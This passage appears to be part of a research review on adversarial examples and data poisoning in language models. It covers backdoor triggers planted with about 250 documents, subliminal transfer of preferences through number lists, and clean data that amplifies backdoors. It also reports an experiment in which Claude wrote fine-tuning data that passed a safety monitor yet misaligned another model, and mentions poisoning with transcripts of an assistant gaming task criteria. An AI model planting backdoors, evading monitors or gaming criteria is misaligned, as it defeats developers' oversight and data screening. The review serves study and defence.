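For the test-time attack, the object is an input and B is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If an image had 3,072 independent colour values and the classifier erred on 1% of images, an attacker could make it err on 99% of them by replacing at most 168 values in each. For poisoning, the object is the training set, its parts are the training examples, and B is the set of training sets that lead the victim to misclassify a chosen target. If there are 50,000 examples and honest training has a 1%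 chance of getting the target wrong, an attacker can cause the error for 99% of training sets by replacing at most 679 examples, or 1.4%, in each. The replacements have correct labels, because honest sampling could have produced every training set in B.

The number of replaced examples depends only weakly on how rare the failure is. If training on clean data got the target wrong only once in a million runs, the number would rise from 679 to 927. This also limits what partition voting or any other defence can certify. If a training method has a 1% chance of failing on a target, no certificate can cover the replacement of 679 examples for more than 1% of training sets.

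The poisoning half of the theorem has the more realistic premise, since researchers routinely assume that training examples are independent draws. But it requires an attacker who sees the whole training set, knows exactly how the victim trains and has unlimited computing power. It proves that suitable replacements exist without giving a practical way to find them. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of poisons the attacker needs, and experiments in some settings have used fewer. MetaPoison, for example, used about 25 against a network that was already trained.

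The premise is much less certain for photographs. Neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other, and replacing 168 colour values with arbitrary ones is different from shifting every value in the image by eight levels. The paper also proves results for other distributions and distances, including points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody knows the distribution of natural images. If it is less concentrated than these examples, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and the fragility of today's networks would come from how they are trained.

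## Do the same links hold in language models?

Some of the links hold in language models. Researchers have planted backdoors in these models and taught them through hidden signals. Adversarial examples carry over less directly, because text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel.

Words can't be changed in tiny steps, as a pixel's colour value can when it moves from 120 to 121. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker can still compute a gradient, but a small step along it usually leads to a list that matches no token. A text attacker has to misspell, replace or add words, and a reader can see every change. The budget therefore requires the altered sentence to keep a meaning that fits its original label, or the text to look like something a person would write. Optimised strings may look like nonsense, but they can also change a language model's behaviour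 and sometimes transfer to other models.

Checking only a model's answers can miss the effect of a text attack. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness* (2022) gives the example of a model that labels a sentence the same way before and after an attack, but bases the first label on the word "clever" and the second on the neutral word "cinema".

The paper also describes a form of adversarial training, different from the image version, in which the defender attacks the model to collect adversarial sentences, then trains it further on a dataset that includes them. With images, training on a fixed set of correctly labelled adversarial examples poisoned the network. The text version probably avoids this because the original sentences stay in the training set. A little clean data also undid most of the damage with images.

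### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Poisoning carries over to language models more directly, since an attacker can put a trigger phrase on a web page as easily as a sticker on a photograph. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

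The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

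The trigger stayed the same throughout, but Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning theory would require one about 2.2 times as strong for so large a fall in the poison's share. Larger models might make up the difference by learning more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoning. But model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a single model. They took the finished Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further (fine-tuning) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

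The extra data in that test did not contradict the backdoor. The competing examples paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, and Souly and colleagues always used as many of these as poisoned examples. The Nightshade results for image generators are consistent with this, since a poisoned picture of a car competes only with clean pictures of cars.

Both planted behaviours were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a commercial model receives. In another experiment, they made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly weakened the backdoor at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned data through training.

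*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a case in which the percentage of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, and both sets were 40% poisoned. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the result would be the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough. But it is a reason not to treat 250 as a constant for every behaviour and kind of training.

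### Learning a trait from unrelated numbers

A poisoned document that ends in gibberish is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that training data can also change a model through a signal no reader would notice, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
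2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student answers "cat" more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found that the student usually had to start from the same model as the teacher, and they gave a theoretical reason. The argument is simplest for a teacher whose weights have changed slightly, from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, while the student starts at θ₀. Let J(x) be the table of slopes showing how a model's outputs on input x respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to

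η Σₓ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The dot product of this change with Δ is η Σₓ ‖J(x)Δ‖², which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student away from the teacher in weight space, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has different slopes J′(x), so the argument no longer applies.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) studies an image version of the experiment, also introduced by Cloud and colleagues. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that play no part in the task. The student trains only on images of random noise and copies only the extra outputs, yet it learns to recognise digits.

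Subliminal learning resembles the training of new networks on relabelled adversarial images, which worked because the perturbations contained what Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features. In both cases a model learns something real from data that look wrong or meaningless to a person. But a perturbation is a pattern in the pixels, so any network that receives the pixels can learn from it, even one with a different architecture. The signal in the argument above has meaning only relative to a particular set of weights, so subliminal learning mostly works between closely related models.

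### How closely related must the models be?

Later work has weakened the requirement of a shared starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models whose starting weights and training data could be varied separately. Each teacher preferred a particular animal, and each student trained on numbers its teacher generated. The study compared these students with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

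| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

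The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer between unrelated models happened far too often to be chance, so it does not require a shared starting point, but the effect was typically small. Most of these results came from the Pythia family, where the strongest transfer between different models tended to follow long training that made the student worse at ordinary text.

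Tang and colleagues then looked for the signal in the numbers. They generated new lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random, according to how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. The replacements did not depend on the prompt or on the other numbers, yet the lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, though only 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. Any model can learn simple frequencies, so a preference carried this way is closer to a non-robust feature than the weight-space argument suggests.

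Ordinary sentences carry hidden preferences between models more easily. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, teacher models with a favourite leader, place or religion answered open-ended questions, and student models from other families picked up the preference when trained on those answers. The answers read naturally but still contained associations with the favourite, so the effect is not strictly subliminal. The associations could also lead a student to the wrong favourite, as when one trained on pro-Stalin data came to prefer Lenin.

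### Competing explanations and failed replications

One early explanation for the transfer was that some tokens are entangled, so training a model to produce a certain number also makes it more likely to output "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer persisted when they trained only on numbers without such a link. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), they traced it instead to a few positions where teacher models with different preferences would produce different tokens. Removing these positions from the training loss mostly stopped the transfer.

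In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how those positions could convey a preference. They found that an instruction such as "you love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector v to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that v could produce directly were mostly the ones that students learned.

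A vector v for "cat" has some effects that make sense to people, such as more talk of cats, and others that are peculiar to one model, such as a slight change in which numbers it outputs. Filtering removes the sensible effects. A related student can reproduce the peculiar ones by learning v, which also gives it the preference for cats. In an unrelated model, there is no reason for those numbers to be linked to cats. Superposition would produce side effects like these, because changing one feature also changes others that share its dimensions, but so far that connection is only an analogy.

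The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teachers followed an instruction, and transfer failed for a more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They did find it in other models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

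The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Students trained with one system prompt named the wolf in up to 97.9% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most 13.3% when tested with none. The prompt therefore acted much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are free to change. They found that penalties that restrict how much the weights change can bring it back, as LoRA does, even though such limits might be expected to protect unrelated behaviour. They also found that more data strengthens the effect.

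Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA, by training every weight of a 160-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. The results may differ because plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer 2.7-fold in Gemma and 1.8-fold in Llama. This supports the view that much of the signal depends on accidental structure in the weights.

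A preference for cats is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that the same channel can also transmit a backdoor, a tendency to cheat in a task environment and a better ability to count letters. These results also depended on the exact set-up.

### Clean data that switch a backdoor on

In the image experiments, adding clean data usually weakened a poison, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it strengthened one. They had a teacher model, instructed to answer only in German, write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. A student fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the student gave German answers to 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

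Longer training does not explain the result, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Simply adding more poisoned lists did not work either, since 20 times as many produced at most 4% German answers. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

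Every poisoned prompt contains both the number task and the name, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues explain what happens next with a small regression model. Let u be the student's weight on the task and v its weight on the name. Their model amounts to

minimise over u and v: n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c)u² + c v²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a and c penalise changes to the student, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. An ordinary question mentions Michael without the number task, so the student's tendency to answer it in German is v. The solution is

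v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The number task fills most of the prompt and the name is a single word, so a smaller weight on the task than on the name is enough to have the same effect on the answer. This makes a much smaller than c. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, v is 0.03. The student associates German with the task and doesn't use it when the conversation turns to something else. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises v to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76, because the student is then trained on many examples of the task without German.

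Turner and colleagues solved the same problem for correctly labelled image backdoors by making the pictured object harder to recognise. Clarke and colleagues instead gave the model evidence against the competing explanation.

As clean data accumulate, v approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), so adding more clean text eventually changes little. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, which may explain why Souly and colleagues found that attacks need a near-constant number of them. But under the formula, v stays below about 0.03 without clean data, however much poison there is, and one of the two language models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

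The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In three other experiments, the poisoned data visibly contained unusual names, cheating or wrong labels.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Effect without clean data | Effect with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic names of birds | The name Michael | 8.1% of answers in a 19th-century persona | 71.9% |
| Transcripts of an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks | A system prompt asking for this | 6.7% of answers misaligned | 15.7% |
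| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | The patch | 9.8% of other digits with the patch read as 7 | 60.5% |

For the gaming transcripts, an answer to an unrelated question counted as misaligned if a second model judged it harmful. The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time. In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4. When they instead added 9,000 images of the other digits, the figure fell to 6.2%, so the clean data had to resemble the poison.

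The language experiments used two small models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. They do not establish how often the effect would arise by accident in a large training run. But they show that someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone can wrongly conclude that it is safe.

### Data that pass a safety screen

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect can follow from training on bad advice or other harmful content, and even on harmless or unrelated data. Developers screen training data partly to prevent this.

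Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen of this kind at Anthropic. They asked Claude to write fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model, and let it practise against a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still misaligned the small model. The test favoured the attacker because Claude could consult the monitor freely, and Anthropic also uses other defences.

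Data of this kind combine the two attacks. An already trained monitor misjudges the text, much as a classifier misjudges an adversarial example, and another model then learns the wrong behaviour by training on the same text. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned frog image also combined them, but it had to stay close to an original image, whereas Claude wrote whole texts without that constraint.

A poisoner also needs the data to work on the victim model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to emergent misalignment. All the models tested became misaligned when trained on the same dataset. One model's influence scores helped identify the influential examples for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores. Poisons for image classifiers likewise usually work best when the model used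 to craft them resembles the victim.

### Where the evidence still comes from images

Gradient-based poisoning has a direct counterpart in text. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised training text so that a language model learned chosen responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data. This resembles the targeted attacks on image classifiers.

The role of non-robust features is less certain. Subliminal learning shows that language models can learn from signals people cannot see, but not that optimised strings work by activating patterns that are useful on ordinary text. A more direct test would repeat the relabelling experiment with altered sentences instead of perturbed photographs.

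The guarantee that adversarial training gives against small image poisons does not carry over easily to language models either. It holds only if every change the poisoner could have made falls within a set limit, and no such limit covers every plausible document an attacker could write.
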